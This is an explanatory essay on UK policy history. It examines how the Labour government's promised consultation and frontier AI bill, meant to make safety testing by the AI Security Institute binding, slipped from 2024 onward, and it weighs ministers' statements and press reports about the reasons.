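# How the UK's promised consultation on a frontier AI bill slipped from 2024 to 2026

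## What was promised, and how a UK bill reaches Parliament

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. A UK government body tests these models for dangerous capabilities, but the companies take part voluntarily. Keir Starmer's Labour government, which took office in July 2024, said it would change that by law. Its proposed frontier AI bill, a short law, would have placed binding requirements only on the developers of the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, promised to consult the public and industry "shortly" on the proposals.

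By 4 December 2026 there was no sign of the consultation or the bill, and the government had abolished Kyle's old department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Ministers and their spokespeople had explained the delay on the record several times. Newspapers had reported other reasons, usually from unnamed sources, which did not always agree with the official explanations. To judge which of these fit the dates, it helps to know what Labour had promised and how slowly a British bill moves even when nobody is delaying it.

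### The manifesto and the King's Speech

Labour first made the promise to voters in its 2024 election manifesto. The chapter on growth, *Kickstart economic growth*, pledged to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI ...". Because the pledge was for binding regulation, another voluntary code would not honour it. Labour gave no date and did not say what the companies would have to do.

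The second promise came on 17 July 2024 in the King's Speech. The monarch reads this speech to open a parliamentary session, but the government writes it to set out the bills it plans for that session. According to the official text, *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation to place requirements on" those developing "the most powerful artificial intelligence models".

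That wording is weak compared with the rest of the speech. AI was the only subject on which ministers promised to *seek* legislation. The speech said the government "will legislate" on workers' rights, "a Bill will be introduced" on bus services and football, and "draft legislation will be published" on leasehold reform.

In the published text, officials also put the name of a bill in brackets after most of the legislative promises, but not after the line on AI. The missing name is weak evidence that the programme had no AI bill, because the promises on junk food advertising and on VAT for private school fees have no bill name either (tax changes go into a separate finance bill). The list of bills in the briefing notes, the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), is better evidence. It has forty entries, four of them draft bills, and none is an AI bill. It does include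 the Digital Information and Smart Data Bill and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Harbottle & Lewis' *The King's Speech and the AI Bill* identifies as the relevant technology bills. The King mentioned neither of those in the speech, although he did mention AI legislation, which had no bill on the list.

Journalists immediately noticed that the speech contained no AI bill. The BBC's *King's Speech summary* listed AI among the things the government had left out, "despite press reports" that a bill was coming, and Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) observed that ministers had "stopped short of proposing any specific laws". Lawyers advising clients that day had little to work with. Beyond the King's sentence on AI, Edwards and Bond, in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, could quote only a phrase from Starmer's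 introduction to the notes, about looking to "strengthen safety frameworks".

The two promises therefore commit Labour to different things. The manifesto makes a firm commitment on substance but gives no timing. The King's Speech promises only to try, and names no bill or session. Strictly, the government could let the whole session pass without an AI bill and not break the promise in the speech, though the manifesto pledge would remain unmet. Nine days after the speech, Kyle spoke of "legislative proposals" and of consulting on them soon, and most later complaints about delay are based more on his statement than on the speech.

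### From a policy to an Act

A bill is a proposed law that becomes an Act when both Houses of Parliament have passed it and the monarch has given assent. Most of what matters for the frontier AI bill happens before a bill reaches Parliament. The Cabinet Office's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025), a manual for civil servants, describes that stage.

A department normally starts by publishing its ideas. It may issue a green paper or consultation document for discussion, then a white paper with more detailed proposals. It holds one or more rounds of public consultation, then publishes a response summarising what people said and what it now intends to do. The previous, Conservative government had reached this stage with its own AI policy. It wanted existing regulators to handle AI under a common set of principles, as Pinsent Masons explained before the election. *A pro-innovation approach to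 AI regulation* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024) was its response to a consultation on that approach.

Consultation is customary but not compulsory. The guide describes it as what "usually" comes first, and elsewhere asks departments to leave time for it "where appropriate". But skipping a consultation becomes awkward once a minister has promised Parliament one on a particular set of proposals, so Kyle's promise meant that, in practice, his bill had to wait for it.

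Before a bill can reach Parliament, the department behind it must bid for a place in the session's programme. Bids go to the Parliamentary Business and Legislation Committee, a Cabinet committee chaired by the Leader of the House of Commons, which usually receives about twice as many as there are places. The committee weighs political priority (a manifesto commitment helps), urgency, whether the aim could be achieved without a bill, and how far the department's work has progressed. A different Cabinet committee has to agree the policy itself. Parliamentary Counsel, the government's specialist lawyers, normally start drafting on the department's instructions only once the bill has both a place and an agreed policy. The business committee then approves the final text, and a minister introduces the bill in the Commons or the Lords.

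The government can also publish a bill in draft, so that parliamentarians can examine it before it is formally introduced. The business committee looks favourably on bills that have been published in draft, but does not guarantee them a place. Parliament cannot pass a draft bill, so the government must still introduce a finished version.

A bill that misses one King's Speech usually has to wait for the next, because the programme is planned months ahead. In the example in the UK government's guide, the committee asks for bids nine to ten months before a session begins and reviews progress at five to six months, and Cabinet settles the programme a month before the speech. For a session opening in May, the call for bids would come the previous July or August. A department that bids late needs a very strong case, because its bill will probably displace another. Government legislation tends to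 get no more than a third of the time in the Commons chamber. The wait for the next speech depends on the length of the session, which is often about a year, but the session that opened in July 2024 was still running in the spring of 2026.

None of this legally prevents the government from introducing a bill. The Institute for Government's *What was in the 2024 King's Speech?* notes that a government can later introduce bills that were not in the speech. Departments can make urgent bids at any time, and the committee may give a politically important bill a place before officials have worked out the details, if it is confident the bill will be ready. A shortage of parliamentary time therefore constrains an individual department, but for the government as a whole it is more a matter of priorities, because Cabinet decides which bills get the time.

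The guide also gives a precise sense to a phrase that sounds like a brush-off. Before a bill has a place in the programme, ministers may say only that they will legislate "when parliamentary time allows", and they may say that only if colleagues have already agreed the policy. A minister who follows the rule and still avoids the phrase may therefore be signalling that the policy itself is unsettled. (The edition dates from September 2025, and its timetable cannot have applied to the speech of July 2024, which came less than two weeks after the election. It is a guide to what should have happened afterwards.)

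### What the short bill was meant to do

The frontier AI bill would have built on an existing arrangement. In November 2023 nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed with several governments to submit frontier models for safety evaluation before deployment, according to *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025). In Britain the testing falls to the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons technology committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks.

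Within months, people disagreed about how much the companies had agreed to. Ian Hogarth, who chaired AISI, said they had accepted government testing before release and that AISI was now doing it. The Financial Times, in a February 2024 report that China Daily relayed, instead described the limits of relying on voluntary agreements. The government's own statement somewhat supports the newspaper. Where AISI found risks, a spokesperson said, "we would expect them to take any relevant action ahead of launching". The government could only expect this, because a voluntary agreement gave AISI no power to demand a model or delay its release.

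Labour, still in opposition, proposed that same month to give the agreement legal force. Under the plan, as reported in Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data*, companies would have to share their test results with the government, tell officials if they planned to develop systems above a certain level of capability, and run safety tests under "independent oversight".

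In office, ministers described a narrower bill. Kyle's written statement to Parliament of 26 July, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), confined the proposals to "the small number of developers of the most powerful AI models" and ruled out new rules for people who merely use AI. According to Steptoe's *The UK's AI framework still in developmental stages*, Kyle and a junior minister, Baroness Jones, separately indicated that the bill would make the voluntary agreements legally binding and put AISI "on a statutory footing" with a permanent remit. According to *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* (Hersey, 2024), by December 2024 Kyle was telling lawmakers that developers would face no stricter conditions on safety testing than they already accepted, and that AISI would move to arm's length from government. That article appeared the day after Kyle gave evidence to MPs, which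 is transcribed in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024). The duty to notify officials of planned systems does not appear in any of these later accounts.

The outline of the bill comes from ministers' own words, some of them reported second-hand. The press supplied the rest, above all the Financial Times, which reported on a meeting between Kyle and large technology companies in the summer of 2024. Computing, following that report, said Kyle had assured the companies that the law would do only two things and would not become a "Christmas tree bill" (one to which everybody adds an extra clause). TipRanks' *UK's AI bill will be narrowly focused on most advanced models* attributes the details to people briefed on the discussions, and gives the second aim as turning AISI into "a government body". AISI was already a government body, and Kyle's later talk of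 arm's length suggests that the summary had garbled a plan to make it an independent one.

The bill's central duty is also less settled than coverage tends to imply. In *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill to be further delayed* (PoliticsHome, 2025), the MP Sarah Olney quoted Kyle as saying that Labour would "legislate to require the Frontier AI labs to release their safety data". Under that duty, a company could run the tests itself and pass on the results. Press accounts, including Jackson's, describe a much more intrusive duty to hand over the model itself so that AISI can test it before deployment. That is a reasonable inference, because the 2023 agreements covered government testing and the bill would have made them binding, but it is still an inference. The government never published the bill, so nobody outside can check how it defined a "most powerful" model, what penalty it set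 for refusing, or whether AISI could have stopped a release. In June 2025, ministers reportedly turned to a separate, "comprehensive" bill covering copyright as well as safety.

### Three documents, three dates

Coverage of the delay often treats the consultation, a draft bill and the bill itself as the same thing, which matters because people gave a different date for each.

Ministers promised the consultation on the record. In July 2024 Kyle said it would come "shortly"; by March 2025 a DSIT spokesperson was saying "in due course". The first date for the bill itself came from the press. Iptegrity's *Whatever happened to the AI Bill?* cites the Financial Times for the government's plan to have a bill "ready" by the end of 2024, while TipRanks has it "released" later that year. A bill can be ready, meaning that lawyers have finished drafting it, long before a minister introduces it. According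 to Jackson, Kyle said in November 2024 that he would bring in the legislation in the next year.

The evidence for a draft bill is the weakest. In Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, published in spring 2026, the sponsor of a private member's bill on AI recalled talk of "a draft bill ready to go at the end of 2024" but didn't say who the claim came from. It could well be a repeat of the Financial Times report with one word added. The sponsor also mentions a consultation "heralded late last Autumn", meaning autumn 2025, which could be mistaken for the one Kyle had promised the year before.

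The consultation on the frontier AI bill is easily confused with a separate one on copyright. In September 2024 Feryal Clark, the AI minister, said she was bringing forward legislation on the use of copyrighted work to train AI, with a consultation possible as early as October. According to Taylor Wessing's *New UK government, new AI legislation* (2024), she later said she had meant a series of round-table meetings. Neither remark is evidence about the timing of the frontier AI bill.

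The 2024 dates are also hard to reconcile. If a consultation opened in the autumn, the government would have had almost no time to collect replies, respond to them and finish drafting a bill by December. Perhaps it meant to publish a draft bill and consult on the text, which the UK government's guide allows and which would be consistent with all three dates. Otherwise, the end-of-2024 date for the bill was probably never realistic, and missing it is weak evidence that anyone blocked the bill. The lack of a consultation document is harder to explain by procedure, because one is much quicker to produce than a bill.

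## July to December 2024: the consultation that was expected before Christmas

Kyle promised the consultation on 26 July 2024 in a written statement, which a minister puts on Parliament's record without a debate. "We will shortly launch a consultation on these legislative proposals," he wrote, adding that he wanted to draw on the expertise of the AI industry, academics and civil society. Baroness Jones made the same statement in the House of Lords that day.

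The promise comes at the very end, and most of the statement is about something else: the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a plan for growing the industry that Kyle had asked the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford to develop. Kyle gave Clifford until September to deliver his recommendations. He set no deadline for the consultation, so there was never a particular day on which he had plainly broken his word. (In her article for PoliticsHome, Olney also dates to 26 July 2024 a remark by Kyle that ministers "remain committed to bringing forward AI legislation". It isn't in the written statement, and she quotes identical words from another minister in the summer of 2025, so she may have the date wrong.)

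Ministers soon repeated the promise of a consultation. Jones did so in the Lords in late July, according to Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2024), a newsletter from a group that campaigns on data policy. Kyle then did so at a breakfast that he and the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, hosted for technology companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia.

Kyle's officials had earlier work to build on. Bloomberg News' *UK Starts Drafting AI Regulations for Most Powerful Models* (2024) reported in April, when the Conservatives were still in power, that DSIT was in the early stages of devising legislation on the most powerful models. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the government to delay a consultation until after France had hosted an AI conference in late 2024 or early 2025. The conference took place in Paris in February 2025. Kyle seemed to promise a faster consultation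 when he said "shortly". DSIT published no consultation in 2024, which was consistent with the old plan, but nobody reported that the new government had kept it.

People had also begun to suggest why the King's Speech contained no AI bill. According to the Guardian, as cited by Connected by Data, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had taken its place. Kyle said he had learned of a cyber-security problem within hours of taking office. GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* quoted a technology executive who had told the Financial Times of a suspicion that ministers "didn't want to upset their growth narrative". A commentator in the same article thought limits on the number of bills per department might have contributed.

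The cyber bill and the limit on bills could each explain why there was no AI bill, but not why there was no consultation, which needs no place in the legislative programme. The worry about growth could explain both, because a consultation proposing new duties might unsettle investors almost as much as a bill. But that explanation was only one executive's guess, and Kyle had argued the opposite in his statement, writing that the proposals would help growth by "ending regulatory uncertainty for AI developers". By that reasoning, a delay would prolong the uncertainty and hold back growth.

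### A bill "later this year"

The Financial Times gave the first date for the bill in August 2024, in a report by Anna Gross and George Parker on Kyle's assurances to technology companies. The discussions it described probably included the breakfast, though no account of the report mentions it.

TipRanks' summary does not make clear whether Kyle himself told the companies to expect the bill that year or the journalists got the date from someone else. Later accounts did not make this distinction. By 17 October, the law firm RPC was telling clients in *The UK's new AI Bill* (2024) that Kyle had "announced" a bill expected that year, and that a consultation was likely before the end of 2024. RPC also expected the bill to set principles for any business that develops, deploys or uses AI. But Kyle had told Parliament that he would avoid new rules for those using AI, so I would not rely on RPC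 for what he announced.

### Clark's two subjects

At the Labour Party conference, Clark suggested that there would be a consultation on copyright in October, but she soon corrected this. She then pointed to round tables, which Taylor Wessing said were meant to settle the dispute between AI companies and the creative industries. According to Wiggin's *Copyright and Generative AI*, she said at the Times Tech Summit that autumn that she expected the government to propose a solution by the end of the year.

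On 14 October Clark answered two written questions from MPs, one on copyright and one on frontier AI. She retreated further on copyright, writing that "No decision has been made on whether to legislate" (Parallel Parliament, *Data Processing*, 2024). She was much firmer on frontier AI. She wrote that the government "will establish legislation" and would launch "a full public consultation shortly" to improve its proposals before presenting them to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Anyone comparing the two answers would have expected the frontier AI consultation to open first.

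When an MP asked when the consultation on frontier AI would appear, Clark replied "shortly", the word Kyle had used eleven weeks earlier. Kyle had said in July that the bill would put AISI on a statutory footing, but Clark said only that it would "strengthen the role" of the institute. In *UK consultation on AI legislation will kick off 'shortly,' minister says*, Hersey (2024) read this as an apparent step back from the earlier commitment. Three weeks later Kyle again promised to make AISI an independent body. Clark may have been summarising loosely, but the changes in wording are a small sign that ministers had not settled the policy.

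### The timetable on 5 November

When Donald Trump won the US presidential election on 5 November 2024, 102 days had passed since Kyle said the consultation would come "shortly", and three weeks since Clark said the same. The consultation was late by any ordinary reading of that word.

When Americans voted, seven weeks remained to meet the Christmas target for the bill. Clark had told Parliament that the consultation would come first, and seven weeks was hardly enough for both. Unless ministers meant to publish a draft bill and consult on that, they had almost no chance of meeting the target.

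The next day, at the Financial Times' Future of AI summit, Kyle gave a new date, later than Christmas. He said the legislation would come "in the next year", according to an extract from the newspaper's report in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. *Policy Highlights, Week of November 4, 2025* (Makaryan, 2024) took this as a pledge to introduce a bill in 2025, while the law firm Stephenson Harwood told clients to expect legislation within twelve months.

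Accounts of a second commitment in the speech differ more seriously. According to the extract on Slashdot, Kyle said MPs would receive the bill in the current *parliament*, the period between general elections, which can last five years. Tech Monitor reported that it would come in the current parliamentary *session*, which ended in spring 2026. The extract's wording, which commits Kyle to much less, is probably more reliable because it comes from the newspaper that hosted the event.

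Trump's victory was at most hours old when Kyle spoke. Kyle may have changed his timetable that morning, but it's much more likely that he already knew he would miss Christmas. The election result cannot explain the fourteen weeks before it, although it may have prolonged the delay, as Labour sources later claimed. Ministers could also have been waiting to see who won, which would fit the dates, but none of the accounts from that autumn mentions it.

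Kyle may also have been waiting for Clifford's action plan, which was to consider regulatory reform among other things. It would have been sensible to publish the plan before consulting on new rules. Kyle said on 31 October that it was "landing in the coming weeks and months", according to *UK plan for AI regulatory reform may yet be months away* (Hersey, 2024). The government published it on 13 January 2025, according to *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (UK Parliament, 2025), but no consultation on frontier AI followed. Waiting for the plan or the Paris conference might therefore explain the delay in autumn 2024, but not why it continued after both had passed.

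### Christmas or March

Later accounts give three different dates for when the government originally expected to have a bill, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

The Christmas date is the best supported. In February 2025 The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025) reported that ministers had originally intended to publish the bill before Christmas, and quoted a senior Labour source as saying, "They said let's try and get it done before Christmas". The source is anonymous but was describing the plan directly, and the Financial Times had reported much the same timing in August 2024. However, "let's try" makes the date sound like an ambition, and I have seen no minister give it on the record.

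Lord Holmes, the sponsor of the private member's bill, gave no source for his claim in Computer Weekly about a draft bill, but it has some independent support. Another of the Guardian's sources said officials had prepared "an iteration of the bill" months before February 2025. But the senior source told the newspaper there were still "no hard proposals" on what the legislation would look like. The two sources could both be right if lawyers had drafted a version that ministers had not agreed. That would also explain why DSIT had some kind of text but nothing it was willing to put out for comment.

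The March 2025 date has the weakest support. It comes from an article by Chambers and Partners, a publisher of legal directories, titled *UK AI Bill loading… considerations for in-house counsel* (2025), which gives no source for it. Chambers attached the date to the comprehensive bill covering copyright, but the press did not report that plan until June 2025, so March cannot have been its original date. The article also dates the passing of the EU's AI Act to June 2025, although the Act had come into effect by August 2024. The March date may be a misremembered version of when lawyers expected the consultation. In January 2025 the law firm Osborne Clarke wrote in its *Regulatory Outlook* that the consultation had "yet to materialise" and that it expected it fairly early that year.

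March can be disregarded, and the other dates conflict less than they seem to. Ministers privately hoped to have a bill, perhaps in draft, by Christmas, and in November Kyle publicly postponed it to 2025.

### The consultation that did open

On 17 December 2024 the government opened a consultation on copyright and AI, but not the one it had promised on the frontier AI bill. Clark had told MPs on 3 December that the copyright consultation would come "soon", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

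UK Parliament's *AI and Copyright Consultation* (2024) describes a proposed exception that would let AI developers train on copyrighted material at scale unless the owners had reserved their rights. Owners who did so could license their work and charge for it. Developers would also have to be more open about the material they used. The consultation also asked about labelling AI-generated work and about digital imitations of performers.

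DSIT was therefore able to publish a consultation on a difficult AI question that winter, so a general lack of capacity does not explain why it published nothing on frontier AI. It was also running a third consultation, on a self-assessment tool for companies that use AI. Linklaters' *UK's new government makes moves on AI safety* said this would stay open until 29 January 2025.

Ministers consulted on copyright before they had solved the problem. They admitted in the statement that the scheme would work only with a "workable technical system of rights reservation", which they did not yet have. They could have consulted on frontier AI in the same way, setting out options for which models to cover or what powers AISI should have.

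The comparison has limits because DSIT did not do the copyright work alone. A minister told MPs that it shared the work with the culture department and the Intellectual Property Office (Parallel Parliament, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The small group of officials who understood frontier models may still have been overstretched.

Ministers were also under more pressure on copyright than on frontier AI. Artists and AI companies both wanted copyright law clarified, and in a Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 11th November 2024*, 2024) the Earl of Devon complained that the courts had to wrestle with the question without legislation. On frontier AI, the companies already had a voluntary agreement, and Kyle told the Financial Times summit that it was "working, it's a good code".

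That remark is the closest the ministers' statements of July, October and November come to an official explanation of the delay. It suggests why Kyle might not have felt any urgency, but he did not offer it as a reason for delay, and he said in the same speech that he would make the agreement binding. Clark did not acknowledge a delay in her October answer on frontier AI. But on copyright, she told MPs that the subject was complex and that the government needed time to listen.

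The Guardian later wrote that Kyle had "appeared to suggest" to a committee that the bill was at an advanced stage. It was probably referring to the hearing of 3 December, transcribed in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). In January 2025 the government replied to the same committee's report on AI governance. It agreed that the country needed AI legislation and, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), said it would publish its consultation "shortly".

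## January to May 2025: reports that the bill was on hold

In January 2025 the government was promising to consult "shortly". By 11 February a minister was saying "in due course", and on 24 February the Guardian reported that the bill had been delayed until the summer at the earliest, as ministers tried to align themselves with Donald Trump's new administration. The Guardian's explanation came from people inside the Labour Party, whereas earlier ones had mostly been guesses by outsiders. Trade papers and law firms soon repeated it, sometimes with more certainty than the sources had expressed.

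### What the Labour sources said

The new date is the best-supported part of the story. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* attributes it to three anonymous Labour sources, a loose description that could cover a minister, an adviser or a backbench MP with a grievance. They were right about the date, since no bill had appeared by summer. But anyone who expected a long delay, for any reason, would also have been right, so the sources' accuracy does little to show whether they knew the cause.

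The other claims each came from one person. The senior source who saw "no hard proposals" also said the bill was "properly in the background". A column in Computing's *IT Essentials* repeated that phrase and advised readers not to bet on seeing the bill before the end of the year. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* paraphrased the source who knew of a version prepared before Christmas as saying that ministers were reluctant to introduce the bill because it could make Britain less attractive for AI research and business.

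Taken literally, these accounts contradict each other and suggest different reasons for the delay. If the senior source was right, ministers hadn't decided what the bill should do, whereas the other account suggests they had decided, or nearly, and then became afraid to go ahead.

Both could still be true if ministers never agreed the early draft, or if they looked at it over the winter and reopened the main questions. Nobody confirmed either explanation, but two ministers discussed the bill with the same committee of MPs that winter, ten weeks apart, so their answers can be compared.

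### "There is no Bill at the moment"

Kyle spoke first, on 3 December 2024, and sounded sure of his plans for the voluntary code and AISI. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript, he doubted that anybody "could go on TV and justify" leaving technology this powerful to a voluntary code. But he gave no date and did not say how far the drafting had got. If the Guardian took his answer to mean that the bill was well advanced, it was probably because he spoke as if he were already making the change.

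On 11 February 2025 the committee questioned Lord Vallance, the science minister, about his work. Jon Pearce, a committee member, asked what progress the bill had made. Vallance replied that the government was "committed to bringing it forward in the legislative programme" and would launch a consultation "in due course", but that he could give no more timelines. Trump had just repealed President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the US government, and Pearce asked whether this had affected the drafting. "As I said, there is no Bill at the moment," Vallance answered, only "a series of discussions around what it might look like".

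The first half of that answer came directly after a promise to legislate, and Vallance was using it to avoid a question, since without a bill there was no drafting for Trump to affect. Quoted alone, it sounds like a cancellation, and without its date it could be mistaken for news from any later year. Vallance didn't say whether the repeal had changed the government's thinking. Alexandra Jones, the senior official beside Vallance, had nothing to add when Pearce asked her.

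Vallance repeated that the bill would cover only frontier AI and would put AISI on a statutory footing. Pearce had also asked whether it would strengthen the testing of models before release, the duty at the centre of Kyle's plan, but Vallance made no commitment on that. He asked what "the appropriate regulation for that cutting-edge work" would be, and said it was important that the big companies *wanted* to work with AISI. Kyle had treated the duty as decided in December, but by February Vallance was treating it as an open question.

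This is the best evidence for the senior source's claim that there were no hard proposals. It is stronger than the claim itself in one respect, because a named minister said it in public, thirteen days before the Guardian's report. One would also expect it if ministers had reopened an earlier draft. Alternatively, Kyle may have sounded more certain in December than his department was, which would make the prepared bill less important than the second source implied.

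A few minutes later, Vallance came closest to giving a reason for waiting. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, asked whether Britain would diverge from the European Union on AI rules. Vallance thought it "pretty pointless" to end up with "completely bespoke regulation in one country", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, and said Britain was looking for ways to harmonise with both the EU and the US. In his experience, countries tend to diverge early on and then quickly need to converge. That view would give a minister some reason not to regulate first, but Vallance never connected it to the missing consultation. It is also unclear how Britain could have harmonised with both partners that winter, when the EU was bringing its AI Act into force and the US was repealing rules.

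### The declaration in Paris

While Vallance was giving evidence in London, world leaders were meeting in Paris for the AI Action Summit, the successor to the safety summit Britain hosted in 2023. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told them he was there "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety (GZERO Media, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025). He warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and urged Europeans to be more optimistic.

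The summit ended with a declaration promising an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that 60 countries signed it, including France, China and India (City AM says 66), but Britain and the United States did not. This was the most visible evidence so far for those who suspected that Labour was adjusting its AI policy to suit Trump.

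A government spokesperson gave other reasons, saying the government agreed with much of the declaration but felt it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with the harder questions about national security. Downing Street said more generally that the declaration "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Reports at the time said the Americans objected to the wording, which reportedly included references to "sustainable and inclusive" AI. Asked about a link, the Prime Minister's spokesman replied, "This isn't about the US." When Baroness Twycross, a minister, wrote to a fellow peer about the decision in July, she repeated the spokesperson's two objections in almost the same words (Twycross, 2025).

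Not everybody found that convincing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the declaration the government disagreed with. That is a fair complaint, although the official objection was to what the text left out. There is also some evidence on the government's side. At the same summit Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cyber-security, so it can't have shared any American aversion to the word "sustainable". The Law Gazette concluded that the two countries had stayed away "apparently for contrary reasons", Britain because the text was too vague and the United States, to judge by Vance's speech, because it disliked precautionary regulation. (Washington never set out its reasons.)

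According to the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, the refusal appeared to come both from a strategic alignment with the US and from Britain's preference, which predated Trump's return, for lighter rules than the EU's. The law firm Pinsent Masons suspected the decision was more a signal to markets and trading partners than a major change of policy. It pointed out that the pledge to legislate on the most powerful systems still stood.

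Even if ministers refused to sign the declaration to please Trump, they may have delayed the bill for a different reason. Refusing to sign a list of aims has few consequences, whereas the bill was a manifesto commitment. The official explanation is also awkward for the government, because if ministers really thought the declaration was too weak on national security, they had a good reason to press ahead with a law that would make companies submit their models for security testing. The refusal is therefore useful evidence of how far ministers might go to stay close to Washington only to someone who already disbelieves their stated reasons.

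### A new name for the institute

Three days after the summit, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the "Safety" in AISI's name would become "Security". Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, called this "a significant change" in how Britain approached AI safety. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* treated the new name and the refusal in Paris as a hint that Britain would follow America in favouring innovation over regulation.

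Kyle denied that the institute was changing direction, saying in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that its work "won't change". Hogarth, the institute's chair, added that it had focused on security from the start. In the same press release, the government announced a new team that would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI, and promised that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". That promise sounds as if Kyle had Washington in mind, since Vance had complained in Paris about AI becoming a tool of censorship, but no one in government said so.

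AISI's new name is poor evidence that ministers had given up on the bill. In a letter to Onwurah about the name, dated 24 February, Kyle wrote that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that he had told AISI to take a leading role in testing models, "open or closed". AISI therefore kept the work that the bill was supposed to make compulsory, although Computing had expected it to stop looking at "the risks of AI" and concentrate on cyber-security and crime.

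Kyle did not mention the bill in the letter, although he was writing to the chair of the committee that had asked about it thirteen days earlier. The Guardian reported the delay on the day Kyle wrote the letter. A letter about a change of name did not need to mention legislation, but it would have been an easy place to reassure her that AISI would soon have a basis in law, if he had wanted to.

In Munich, Kyle also announced an agreement with Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would have bound, to explore how its AI could improve public services. He said the government would seek similar agreements with other leading AI companies. This received less attention than the name change but may matter more. Ministers were seeking partnerships with the same few firms they had promised to regulate, and hoped those firms would help the economy grow. That gave them a reason to move slowly on the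 bill regardless of who was US president.

### Washington or investors

People who blame America for the delay tend to treat two possible worries as one. Ministers may have feared that Trump's government would make trouble for Britain over trade, or that AI companies, most of them American, would invest elsewhere. In Computing's paraphrase, the Guardian's second source was talking about the companies. City AM likewise described ministers as hesitant to discourage investment, particularly from American technology firms.

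Other retellings shifted the emphasis to Trump himself. Jackson wrote that ministers were holding the bill back "in an attempt to please the Trump administration", and Computing, in its own summary, wrote that fears of an American backlash had "repeatedly delayed" it. Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) was more careful. It described "a possible shift in policy" and said Britain "may be seeking" to align itself with Washington, though it also raised doubts about whether the bill would appear at all. All these accounts rely on the Guardian's article, so they add no evidence to it. The only motive they attribute to a particular source is the fear of making Britain less attractive to AI companies, though some of the Guardian's sources may well have spoken about Trump.

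The dates also favour a worry about investment as the motive. Trump won too late to explain the first three months of delay, so "repeatedly" is too strong. The worry about investment could have been there from the beginning, as the technology executive had suggested in July 2024, before the US election.

Trump probably made that worry worse. Once he had repealed Biden's order, a British law would have required more of American companies than their own government did. Trump was also imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the BBC understood that Britain would not retaliate immediately. City AM reported that Peter Mandelson, the British ambassador in Washington, had drafted proposals to make Britain the main hub for American AI investment. A minister reading those proposals in February would have had reason to delay a consultation on new duties for OpenAI and Google.

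The change in official language fits this explanation quite well. The government was still saying "shortly" in January but had switched to "in due course" by 11 February, and Trump took office in between. But the government also published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January, and a department that had just said publicly that it wanted AI companies to expand in Britain might have said less about regulating them anyway, so the timing alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

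Both versions are hard to reconcile with Kyle's insistence that the bill would add nothing to what the companies already accepted, because a law like that seems unlikely to drive anybody away. Perhaps investors didn't believe him, or expected a later government to tighten the duties once they were in statute. Ministers may also have been wary of even a small deterrent. Computing noted that high power prices, carbon taxes and other levies already made data centres more expensive to run in Britain than in the US.

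Ministers were quite likely worried about putting off AI companies, and Trump's return plausibly made them more cautious. But none of these accounts mentions anyone in Washington asking Britain to drop the bill.

### Onwurah's warning

A month after the Guardian's report, Onwurah told the newspaper that in late 2024 she had thought the bill was "coming soon", but that she was no longer so sure. According to Jackson's report of 24 March 2025, she also said her committee had asked Vallance about the missing bill and whether criticism of Europe's approach to AI by Vance and Elon Musk was the reason for its absence.

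Onwurah was better placed than most to know why the bill was delayed. She chaired the committee that scrutinises the department, belonged to the governing party, and had worked with Kyle on technology policy in opposition. Yet she was still asking, and she gave no sign of having been told privately that Washington was the reason. Her warning shows that the American explanation concerned a senior Labour MP, but it adds no new facts. At the February hearing, Vallance had avoided Pearce's question about Trump, the closest one to hers, so she had no answer to pass on.

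A DSIT spokesperson replied that the government was "clear in its ambition to bring forward AI legislation" and was "continuing to refine" its proposals, on which it would consult "in due course". A spokesperson had said almost exactly the same in February, when the Guardian first reported the delay. No minister gave a date for the consultation, and it had not begun by the end of May.

The spokesperson's reply and the Guardian's story conflict less than they appear to. The spokesperson described what officials were doing, which was "refining" the proposals, and the Labour sources explained why it was taking so long. Officials could have been refining the proposals because ministers were afraid of scaring off investors. The official wording hints at this. The spokesperson said first that the proposals "will incentivise innovation and investment", although the law was meant to make companies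 submit to safety tests. Downing Street had flatly denied that the United States was behind its decision in Paris, but neither spokesperson's statement on the bill contains a similar denial.

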